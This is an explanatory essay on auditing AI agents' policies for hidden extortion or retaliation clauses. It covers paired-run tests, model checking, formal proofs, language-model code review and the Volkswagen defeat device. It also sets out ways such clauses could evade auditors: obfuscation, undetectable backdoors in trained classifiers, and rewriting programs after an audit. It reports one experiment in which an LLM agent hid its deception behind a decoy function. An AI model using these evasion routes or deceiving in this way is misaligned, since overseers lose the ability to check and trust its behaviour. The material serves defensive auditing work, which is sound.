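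In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used taint analysis to measure how far programs written by language models read their opponents' code. Their Opponent Script Access Score marks the input that contains the opponent's code, then traces it through the program's assignments, function calls and conditions. A high score means that the program examines its opponent's code during play, and a low score means that it relies on past moves or on its own logic. (Scores fell after the first round, as the programs changed over repeated rounds.)

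An auditor couldn't clear an agent on a low score alone. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, never reads the opponent's code but retaliates after every defection. To catch it, the auditor would have to mark the opponent's past moves as well as its code, and check whether either leads to a harmful action.

### Running the policy twice

In a paired-run test, the auditor runs agent A's policy twice from the same saved state with the same random numbers, changing only what agent B does. A test script playing B pays in the first run and refuses in the second. If A strikes only in the second run, the refusal must have caused the strike.

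This test resembles the non-interference test from computer security, except that the auditor replaces the refusal with a payment instead of deleting it. The change lets the test catch "strike unless B has conceded", since that policy also treats the two copies of B differently.

A third run, without A, gives the no-interaction baseline. This table shows B's payoff under three policies, assuming that the seller charges 3 for goods worth 5 to B:

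| A's policy | B complies | B doesn't comply | A is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike if B refuses to pay 3 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Strike if B takes A's property | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ship goods only if B pays 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

From the three runs alone, the auditor can identify the first policy as extortion, the second as deterrence and the third as ordinary trade. If the enforcer's published list includes an entitlement, such as a debt, the auditor would use the listed figure instead of the third run.

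If a policy reads other agents' code, the auditor can give it two short programs, one that would pay and one that would refuse. The auditor can also give it a second pair that behave identically but differ in wording. Glass uses the term "intensional" for strategies that react to features of another strategy's text that don't affect its behavior, such as a secret keyword. An agent could use such a keyword to spare its allies and retaliate against everyone else. The second pair would expose this if the auditor knew the keyword.

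Evidence from paired runs is easy to verify because anyone with the policy can repeat them. Striking at random doesn't help an extorter much in avoiding detection. The threat against B works only if A strikes after more than 60% of refusals, so the chance that five repeated tests all miss the strike is at most about 1%.

The method fails when the auditor doesn't test a situation that triggers retaliation. A policy might call for retaliation only on the third refusal, or only if B has more than a certain amount of money. If a policy depends on the last 30 encounters, each with four possible outcomes, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

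### Exploring every state

Model checking avoids some of this work by grouping together histories that leave the policy in the same state. Consider a policy that strikes on the third refusal:

```
refusals = 0
for each encounter:
    if demand(3) != "pay":
        refusals = refusals + 1
    if refusals == 3:
        strike()
        refusals = 0
```

The policy stores only a count of 0, 1 or 2 between encounters, however long the history. A model checker takes a description of these states, the events that move the policy between them, and a rule such as "A never strikes B for refusing". It starts from the first state and follows every possible event until it finds no new states. Here it would return the sequence "refuse, refuse, refuse, strike" as a counterexample. If it explored every reachable state without finding a violation, the rule would hold for histories of any length.

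The tool can also explore two copies of a policy together, giving one a refusal where the other gets a payment. This covers every possible paired run, but it can square the number of states. A policy with 40 bits of memory has up to 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, and two copies have up to 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴. Modern tools can often handle large groups of similar states at once, but a policy with a complicated memory may still exceed their limits. The tool can miss a clause if its description of the policy leaves out something the real code does.

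Programs that search for proofs are especially difficult to check. DupocBot's search is finite, but Duclaux and colleagues consider it impractical to complete. They used proofs, rather than test runs, to establish what such programs do.

### Proving that a clause is absent

A formal proof can cover every input without trying each one. Someone first writes the rule as a mathematical statement, called a specification. For the harm-sensitive rule, the specification might require A's response to leave B at or above its baseline whenever B refuses to give up something it is entitled to keep. A person or a language model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step.

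The proof is short for "never strike", but any attempt at one for "strike if refused" fails at the branch where B refuses, because it would have to show that −5 is at least 0. A failed attempt doesn't always mean that the policy contains a retaliation clause, since a proof may exist but be hard to find.

Until recently, this was impractical for most software because formal verification took years of expert effort, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

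The guarantees are narrower than readers might expect from that total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, and show that the program won't crash or make certain memory errors. They apply to inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Each entry point took about 750,000 lines of proof on average.

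The work also found bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language report on the project, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A tester is unlikely to try that combination, and an auditor might likewise never try the one situation in which a policy calls for retaliation.

For these libraries, Claude turned existing tests into specifications, and "doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every program. A specification for retaliation would need to define entitlements and a baseline, and to model how each action affects other agents. If it banned only calls to `strike()`, the extorter that pays a shop's supplier could still give a valid proof that it complies.

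Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications and models have become the main bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model translate a software kit into formal languages and got 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

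An enforcer could write one specification for a whole market instead of one for each agent, but someone would still have to connect it to each agent's code. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. The enforcer would therefore have to revise the specification as agents found new ways to harm each other.

### Having a language model read the policy

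A language model can read a policy much as a human expert would. The auditor gives it the code and the rule, and it returns a verdict with an explanation. It needs no list of marked data or formal specification and can also read policies written in prose, but its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this kind of reading in December 2025 with the benchmark SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation). It contains 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public research library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 make random choices. A model reads each program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

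To keep models from relying on names such as "TitForTat", the researchers made a second version of each program without comments or informative class names. In a third version, they scrambled nearly every name in the code but left its logic unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model overall, scored 87.6% on the originals, 88.0% on the second version, and 84.2% on the third. It therefore relied mostly on the programs' logic, although deliberate concealment can go much further than changing names.

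Reasoning before answering made a large difference. Mistral Small, a smaller open model, scored 40.2% on the original programs when it answered immediately, worse than a coin toss, and 79.7% when it first worked through the code step by step. Models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices, perhaps partly because even a perfect reader can't always predict a single random run. For example, a program with a 5% chance of defecting each round will cooperate for all ten rounds in about 60% of runs.

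SPARC tests only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, so it doesn't show whether models can find retaliation. Tit-for-Tat counts as fully cooperative in this test because its partner never triggers a punishment.

An auditor could adapt the benchmark by adding a second run in which the partner defects once, in round 5, and otherwise cooperates. Tit-for-Tat would retaliate once, in round 6, while an unforgiving program would defect in all five remaining rounds. Under SPARC's payoffs, a player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 0 for cooperating with a defector, so the partner would lose 3 points to Tit-for-Tat's retaliation and 15 to the unforgiving program's. Models would have to predict both what triggers retaliation and how much it harms the partner.

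### Newer models and harder tests

The models in the SPARC study are now old. More recent evidence comes from finding logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it should follow. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic tested four methods on 21 known bugs using Claude Mythos 5. In one condition the model had to infer the broken rule from the code, and in the other the researchers supplied the rule:

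| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by the model | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (working out which inputs reach each part of the code) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing (trying large numbers of inputs) | 0 | 1 |

When given the rule in the symbolic execution trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the execution tool confirmed only two.

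An auditor's task is closer to the condition with the rule, because the enforcer has to publish a definition of forbidden clauses anyway. The results suggest that auditors should also turn this definition into a specific rule for each program, such as "this agent must not reduce a customer's balance because the customer rejected an offer".

Newer models also did much better at code review without the rule. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because models from Opus 5 onwards could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the same three models found none, one and five, so the newest model clearly improved but still missed four.

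These bugs were accidents, and nobody had tried to hide them. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, because a model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and succeeded if any of them triggered the bug.

### Why 88% accuracy isn't enough

False alarms matter a lot when few agents have a forbidden clause. Suppose 10,000 agents submit policies, 1% of the policies contain such a clause, and a language model correctly classifies 88% of the policies with the clause and 88% of those without it. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, since SPARC's 88% comes from a different task.

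| | Model flags it | Model clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy has a clause** | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| **Policy has no clause** | 1,188 | 8,712 | 9,900 |

The model flags 1,276 policies, about 93% of which are innocent. A low fine could still deter extortion, because the model catches most extorters. If each extorter gains 3 and has to return it when caught, a fine of 0.5 would be enough. But honest agents would pay more than nine-tenths of the fines.

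When a model flags a policy, the auditor can require it to provide a specific situation in which the policy strikes after a refusal but not after a payment, then confirm the difference by running the policy both ways. If the model misread the code, its example would fail this test. This is a better check than having the same model reread the policy, because the model might make the same mistake twice. The remaining false alarms would mostly be disputes about the baseline, such as whether B owed A the money.

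This check would fail to confirm some real clauses, because a model may recognise a clause without finding its trigger. Mythos 5 triggered 20 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed code with the rule supplied. At that rate, the auditor would confirm about 84 of the 88 clauses. The 12 that the model cleared would still go undetected unless another method caught them.

### What no tool can decide

No tool can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program would strike someone for refusing. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Rice's theorem applies only to behavior, so a tool can still always check whether a program's text contains the word "strike".

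To see why, add one line to the original program, where P is some other program that doesn't affect any agent:

```
run P
reply = demand(3)
if reply != "pay":
    strike()
```

If P eventually finishes, this policy contains a retaliation clause. If P runs forever, the policy never reaches the demand and harms nobody. A tool that classified every such policy correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

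The theorem still allows a tool that is right whenever it gives a verdict but sometimes reports "unresolved". An enforcer can decline to register agents whose policies the tool can't resolve.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every programming language. An enforcer could require policies to be written in a restricted language without open-ended loops, or as a table. With ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether B refused and whether B took A's property, a table would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. An auditor could calculate the harm in each one, but agents couldn't use strategies too complicated to fit in the table.

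Another option is to allow any language but stop every program after a fixed number of steps. Every program then finishes, and a tool could in principle try all its inputs. This may be useless in practice, because even a single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Glass considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify a general program written by an opponent, and notes that cooperation based on proofs has worked only in a purpose-built logical language. Players in a program game face this problem because an opponent can submit any program. But an enforcer can choose the language and refuse programs that are too hard to check.

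### When a failed search is hard to prove

A restricted language helps less if it still lets programs search for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues built all their programs from a few types of instruction and limited every search to k symbols. In November 2026 they showed that the outcomes of some match-ups between these programs still depend on an unsolved mathematical problem.

The difficulty arises when a program acts because it didn't find a proof. Someone who wants to prove what the program does must then prove that its search fails, which can take a longer proof than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that contradicts any proof about itself:

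```
AntiBot:
    search for a proof, at most k symbols long,
        that AntiBot defects against its copy
    if the search finds one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If AntiBot found a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false. The proof system proves only true statements, so no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. Now suppose that whenever a search through proofs of up to k symbols failed, a proof of at most k symbols could establish what the program did next. Then a proof of at most k symbols would show that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot's search would find it. This is a contradiction, so for some failed searches, proving what the program does next must take more than k symbols.

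CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. When it meets DupocBot, that statement is false, so its proof search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires showing that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and punishes a program that cooperated with it.

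Nobody knows which outcome is correct for large k. Proving that DupocBot succeeds would settle an open problem about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no contradictions up to a given length. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák established a minimum length decades ago, but mathematicians don't know whether the proof can be kept to about the length of the contradictions it rules out.

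An auditor would have to list this match-up as unresolved and report both possible outcomes. The enforcer could reduce such cases by giving DupocBot a much larger budget than the programs it examines, since a proof that another program's search fails may then fit within that budget. But a larger budget also makes the search take more compute. If each program came with a proof of its own behavior, DupocBot would only have to check that proof, which would take less compute than searching for one.

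### Making the agent supply the proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An enforcer can therefore make each agent's owner prove that its policy contains no forbidden clause, instead of making the auditor look for one. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* describes a similar proposal for code written by language models, in which a provider with plenty of computing power supplies the code and a proof of its safety, and a user with much less power checks the proof. For retaliation clauses, the process could work as follows:

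1. The enforcer publishes a specification, including the entitlements and the harm that each action can cause.
2. The owner submits the policy's code and a proof that the code meets the specification.
3. The auditor confirms that the proof concerns exactly this code and exactly this specification.
4. A proof checker verifies every step.

It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker can be small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

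The formal treatment of program games by Duclaux and colleagues contains about 159,000 lines of Lean, and language models wrote most of it in about two months. To trust the results, a reader needs to examine only ten definitions and the theorem statements, and to rely on an existing library of mathematical logic and on Lean's checker. An auditor could similarly read the specification closely and use a proof checker to verify the proof.

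Machines can check enormous proofs quickly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Two groups from the Lean community certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The groups' precautions would also suit an auditor who has reason to distrust the owner. The groups used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven not to accept an incorrect proof, and ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming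 language.

Rice's theorem doesn't block this approach, because the auditor no longer has to classify every possible program. Owners can write policies simple enough to prove things about. If the specification is right, an owner whose policy contains a forbidden clause can't produce a valid proof, so extorters would have to look for harms that the specification leaves out.

Honest owners would bear part of the burden, since a harmless policy can be hard to prove harmless, like the cooperative programs that DupocBot punishes. If proofs for agents were as long as those for the 123 libraries, small developers might struggle to afford them. An enforcer could help by publishing standard clauses for payment, delivery and self-defence, with proofs that hold for any prices an owner fills in. Owners who wanted something more complicated could pay for their own proof or accept a slower audit that combines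 a language model's reading with paired runs.

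## Hiding a clause by obfuscation

An owner who wants to keep a forbidden clause can try to hide it by obfuscating the program, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same way but is harder to follow. The simplest kind of obfuscation changes names, removes comments and adds irrelevant code. This barely hinders a capable reader. In the SPARC tests, scrambling nearly every name lowered the best model's accuracy by about three percentage points. More elaborate tools haven't lasted long either. Amit Sahai, a cryptographer at UCLA, said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) that attackers typically broke real-world obfuscators within hours of their release.

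Cryptographic obfuscation is more ambitious. To read the program, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. This would protect the program from any reader with a realistic amount of computing power, including a language model far better than today's.

### What cryptography can hide

Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that someone with its code could learn only what they could learn by choosing inputs and watching the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program. Some programs always reveal more to someone who has their code, however thoroughly it has been rewritten.

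This result means that no general-purpose obfuscation tool can guarantee an extorter complete secrecy, but it doesn't help the auditor read any particular policy, because the proof relies on specially designed programs. Even a perfectly obfuscated policy would strike when the auditor ran it and refused its demand. Obfuscation therefore protects an extorter only if the auditor is unlikely to test the situation that triggers the strike.

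The same 2001 paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. According to Communications of the ACM, the obfuscated versions may still leak information, but any information they leak is the same for both.

An owner could use this kind of obfuscation to hide a policy's variable names or how it does its calculations. It isn't guaranteed to hide a retaliation clause, because a policy that strikes after a refusal and one that never strikes give different outputs. Cryptographers have extended the guarantee to some pairs of programs that differ on only a few inputs, provided nobody can efficiently find those inputs. The auditor's main worry is therefore a clause whose trigger is nearly impossible to guess, such as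 a long secret number.

For years it was unclear whether indistinguishability obfuscation was possible, because attackers kept breaking the proposed methods. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then proved that it exists if four assumptions hold. Two are versions of the assumption that nobody can efficiently recover a secret from many equations containing random errors. The third concerns algebraic groups used in some elliptic-curve cryptography, and the fourth is that very simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about groups, but *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidate methods designed to resist quantum attacks.

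In practice, nobody can yet run a useful policy in this form. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in June 2026 that cautious versions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to build a practical version, lists its roadmap as 10% complete.

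The assumptions could also fail. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) describes how recent AI results in mathematics have raised doubts about whether the problems behind encryption are as hard as assumed. The extreme case would be a proof that P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency, told Axios that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. An auditor would gain little overall, because the same advance that exposed obfuscated code could let owners forge the fingerprints and attestations that tie a policy to the running program.

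### Backdoors in trained classifiers

A trained classifier can hide a condition without this machinery. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on ordinary applications, but the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for changing the model's answer. Anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

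Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. If nobody can forge digital signatures, an auditor limited to black-box tests can't efficiently find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. Paired runs would therefore miss it. This guarantee doesn't extend to an auditor who can examine the model's internals.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple training methods. Even an auditor with the complete model, its training data and the random numbers used in training can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that nobody can efficiently find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. They left open whether the result extends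 to other popular training methods.

An efficient audit of models trained in these two ways will pass backdoored models about as often as clean ones. Proofs that a model has no backdoor don't help if they rely only on the finished model, because a method that could produce them for clean models would distinguish those models from backdoored ones.

The auditor could check the training instead. The trainer would prove that it ran an agreed algorithm using random numbers that the auditor supplied or that several parties generated together. But producing this proof takes much more work than the training itself, and is much harder to arrange when the bank is also relying on the company to choose the training method. Remedies that take less work are less reliable. The backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training, and adding random noise to a model's inputs works only if the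 auditor knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.

### A threat has to convince its target

The loan backdoor works even if the bank never learns of it, but an extortion clause fails unless the target knows about it, because otherwise the target has no reason to pay. In the demand game, B pays 3 only if it expects A to strike after more than 60% of refusals. Obfuscation that keeps the auditor from reading A's code also keeps B from reading it, so A has to give B some other reason to believe the threat. To keep the clause hidden, A needs a reason that convinces B but that B can't pass on to the auditor.

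Showing B the clause in private doesn't meet this requirement. B will want evidence that A runs this code, such as a match with the fingerprint of A's registered policy. B can then forward the code to the auditor, who can check the same match, so the clause stays secret only as long as B doesn't share it.

A could instead use a proof that convinces only B. In some zero-knowledge proofs, B sends random challenges and A answers them. The answers convince B because B knows it chose the challenges at random. But B could have fabricated a record of the exchange without A's help, so the record proves nothing to anyone else. Indistinguishability obfuscation would also allow a kind of encryption that lets A plausibly claim to have sent B a different message, as Quanta Magazine explains.

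Even so, B can tell the auditor what A demanded and when. The auditor can then replay the encounter as a paired-run test, and if A strikes only after a refusal, the auditor no longer has to rely on B's word. This works only if the enforcer requires agents to keep complete logs of their inputs.

A replay would miss the clause if the strike also required a secret signal that A's owner sends only after a refusal, because the log of an encounter in which B paid wouldn't contain the signal. But the owner would then have to decide whether to send the signal, and could back down, as with any spoken threat. If another program sends the signal automatically, the threat is credible again, and the auditor needs to inspect that program too.

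Reputation is a bigger problem for the argument, because A can build one without showing anybody its code. Suppose that 5% of agents have a retaliation clause and strike after every refusal, while the rest harm 10% of those who refuse them, for unrelated reasons. B knows what happened after A's previous refusals, all of which ended in harm:

| Previous refusals, all followed by harm | Probability that A has a clause | Probability that A will harm B if it refuses |
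|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 34% | 41% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% |

After two strikes, B does better by conceding, but an enforcer that required 95% certainty couldn't yet impose a fine. A loses 2 in total from the strikes and recovers it when B next concedes 3. A target can reasonably act on weaker evidence than an enforcer needs, so an extorter can persuade its target without giving the enforcer enough evidence for a fine. But the strikes also give the auditor two specific encounters to replay, which may reveal a clause that nobody could find by reading the code.

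### Rewarding victims who report

A hidden clause is therefore safest when its victims stay silent. Suppose B refuses to pay and reports the threat, and the enforcer stops the strike with probability r. B loses 5 if the enforcer fails, but loses 3 by paying, so without a reward, reporting is better only if r is above 0.4. If a successful report earns a reward R, reporting gives B rR − 5(1 − r) on average, which is better than paying only if R exceeds 2/r − 5. This threshold is 5 when r is 0.2 and 15 when r is 0.1.

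B may do better by paying first and reporting in secret. If the report succeeds, B gets its 3 back and collects the reward. If it fails, B is no worse off than if it had only paid, provided that A never finds out and reporting costs nothing.

Reports also make it riskier to threaten many targets with the same policy. If each of 50 victims independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Suppose any report exposes the scheme and forces A to return the entire 150 it took. A fine above about 12.5 would deter A. If the chance of detection were 10% regardless of the number of victims, the fine would have to exceed 1,350.

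With enough reports from victims, an auditor may be able to work out whom else a policy threatens. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that attackers plant only through the labels on training examples. Because the attacker's training procedure has to learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Each victim's report could supply one example of a trigger, although a few reports wouldn't be enough if the attacker had used thousands of examples.

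The result doesn't cover the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because those are inserted into the model in other ways. If a backdoor is based on digital signatures, seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone produce another. An auditor could still use a report of one altered input to confirm that particular violation.

Rewards can also attract false reports, so the enforcer should pay only after independently confirming a threat. The reward should be smaller than the fine the enforcer collects. Otherwise, an owner could set up both an extorter and a victim, have one report the other, and profit from the difference.

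Even so, victims may have good reasons not to report. A might threaten to strike anyone who goes to the enforcer. The enforcer can add a right to report to its published list of entitlements, but a later fine doesn't undo the strike. If A threatens to reveal a secret, reporting the threat may expose it anyway. A can also demand less than the victim would lose by reporting. When the victim is a program, its developers may have given it no way to report, or it may record the payment as an ordinary expense that its owner never notices.

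### Volkswagen's hidden condition

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars is a well-documented case of a hidden condition in widely used code. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, that its engineers had designed software to recognise these tests. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides during a test, but on the road the software weakened the emission controls, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the US standard.

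Engineers were developing the software by 2006, and cars with such software were on sale in the United States from 2009 to 2015. About 585,000 vehicles had it. US law already required manufacturers to describe and justify every device that sensed driving conditions and changed the emission controls in response, but Volkswagen left this one out of its applications.

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues explained what the software checked. When the engine started, it tested whether the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within set ranges. In later versions, it then compared the distance driven and the time elapsed with up to seven profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. The car left test mode if it had strayed from every profile. Staying in test mode by mistake didn't expose the cheating, because the car just ran more cleanly.

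In 2012 parts failed in some cars, and engineers suspected that, because of this caution, the cars were spending too long in test mode on ordinary roads. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check of the steering wheel, which doesn't turn during a laboratory test. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned of a West Virginia University study that had tested three cars on the road and found that two emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. Regulators asked increasingly detailed questions, and the company gave false explanations for more than a year. On August 19, 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted to the device two weeks later.

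The condition was much easier to find in the firmware, the software built into the engine's computer. Its documentation called the check the "acoustic condition", but the harmless-sounding name didn't stop anyone from tracing what the code did. Felix Domke, one of the researchers, found the function in the software of a Volkswagen Sharan and confirmed it by driving the test pattern while recording data, according to the Amara transcript of his talk.

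The team then built a tool called CurveDiff to search firmware without running it. It looked for code that calculated an upper and a lower limit for the distance driven at a given time, then checked whether the actual distance was between them. It flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images spanning eight years.

An auditor can't expect to find an unknown clause this easily, because the researchers already knew that Volkswagen had cheated and had technical documents from car-tuning websites. CurveDiff also searched for only one kind of check, so the team had to identify by hand what they describe as a defeat device in the Fiat 500X. That device made one emission control run less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test. Still, firmware analysis revealed what regulators had missed for years by testing cars from the outside. Kirill Levchenko,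 another of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that laboratory testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore".

Volkswagen's software could work without anyone outside the company knowing about it. An extorter has to convince every target, so its secret should be harder to keep. But the case also gives reason to doubt that people readily report what they know. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but no employee revealed it to US regulators until 2015.

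### Refusing to certify unreadable policies

An auditor can avoid the need to break obfuscation by certifying a policy only if its owner can show that it contains no forbidden clause. An extorter then gains nothing by making its code unreadable. The owner could still protect trade secrets by supplying a proof of compliance that doesn't reveal the code.

The refusal has to depend on evidence that the auditor can check. In January 2015 California's regulator declined to approve Audi's new 3.0-litre diesel models until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they didn't have the same emissions problem. Audi gave that assurance in March, and the regulator approved the cars the next day, even though they contained a defeat device.

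An enforcer could also adopt a disclosure rule from US emissions law, requiring owners to list and justify every condition that changes how their agents treat others. Leaving out a condition would itself be an offence, so the auditor could act without first establishing what the condition was for.

Requiring proof that a policy is harmless would exclude honest owners whose policies are too complex to prove harmless. Suppose that 10,000 agents apply for certification, 100 have a forbidden clause, and a fifth of the honest owners can't produce the proof. The auditor would reject 1,980 honest agents along with the 100 that have the clause. This is worthwhile only if the average agent with the clause would do at least 19.8 times as much harm as the average rejected honest agent would do good. Some owners would switch to simpler policies, which would reduce the loss, but those policies might perform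 worse.

A less burdensome rule would limit what uncertified agents can do. An agent with an unreadable policy could still buy and sell through an intermediary that holds the payment until delivery, as long as the agent had no other way to affect anyone. The auditor would check the intermediary's code instead of the agent's. The limits would also have to cover indirect harm. Agents that need the power to harm others, for example to defend property, would still have to prove that their policies contain no forbidden clause.

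## Policies that change after they are audited

A certificate covers the program that the auditor inspected, but the agent may later act on something else. Suppose A's certified program demands 3 from B and never strikes. A could still end up punishing B for refusing in any of these ways:

- A's owner installs a new version of the program, or the company that supplies A's language model switches to a different model.
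- The program follows an instruction or a memory that reaches it after the audit, such as a message telling it to strike agents that refuse.
- The program tells another agent that B refused, and that agent strikes. The other agent may be a successor that A built.
- A person or a language model rewrites A's program after each encounter, and writes a harsher one if B refused.

### Rewriting after each encounter

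*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the study that introduced the SPARC benchmark, also tested models that keep rewriting their programs. Two agents, both run by the language model Kimi-K2, played ten rounds. Before each round after the first, each agent saw the results so far and the program its opponent had just used. It then wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program. In each round, the two programs played ten moves and could read each other's current code during play.

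The researchers used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a Coin Game, in which players move around a grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Some agents aimed to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to do so with deception where it helped. The researchers did ten independent runs.

In both games, programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each later program with the opponent's program from the previous round and classified only 9.9% as independent of it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the agents had moved from analysing code during play to adapting between rounds.

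The 9.9% figure probably overstates how reactive the agents would be without prompting, because the prompt told them to analyse the opponent's last program before planning. The reactions also included defending against an opponent and copying it, and the study didn't measure how many were punishments. Some retaliation was written into the programs themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many agents settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which an auditor can catch by tracing how a program uses its opponent's past moves.

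Still, the results suggest a way to retaliate that auditing any single program would miss, although the study didn't test for it. Suppose A's first program demands 3 and never strikes. If B pays, A's author submits the same program again. If B refuses, the author submits one that strikes B whatever B does. Neither program responds to B's choice, so taint analysis finds no path from a refusal to a strike, and paired runs of each program give the same result whether B pays or refuses. Another rule might forbid the second program as an unprovoked attack, but neither program contains a retaliation clause, because the author retaliates by choosing which program to submit.

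The auditor can look for it by applying the paired-run test to the program's author. If the author is a language model, the auditor gives it two histories that differ only in whether B paid, and compares the programs it writes. The auditor would need to repeat this many times because a model's output varies, but the cost is modest, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments. A human author is harder to test this way, so the auditor would have to rely on records of past rewrites.

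The auditor should also ask for the author's plans. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move". The finished program left out the decoy, but the plan, which the opponent never saw, described the intended deception in plain English.

### Whether the author would follow through

A threat to retaliate by rewriting the code is less credible than one written into fixed code, because the author can still decide against a strike that would lower A's payoff by 1.

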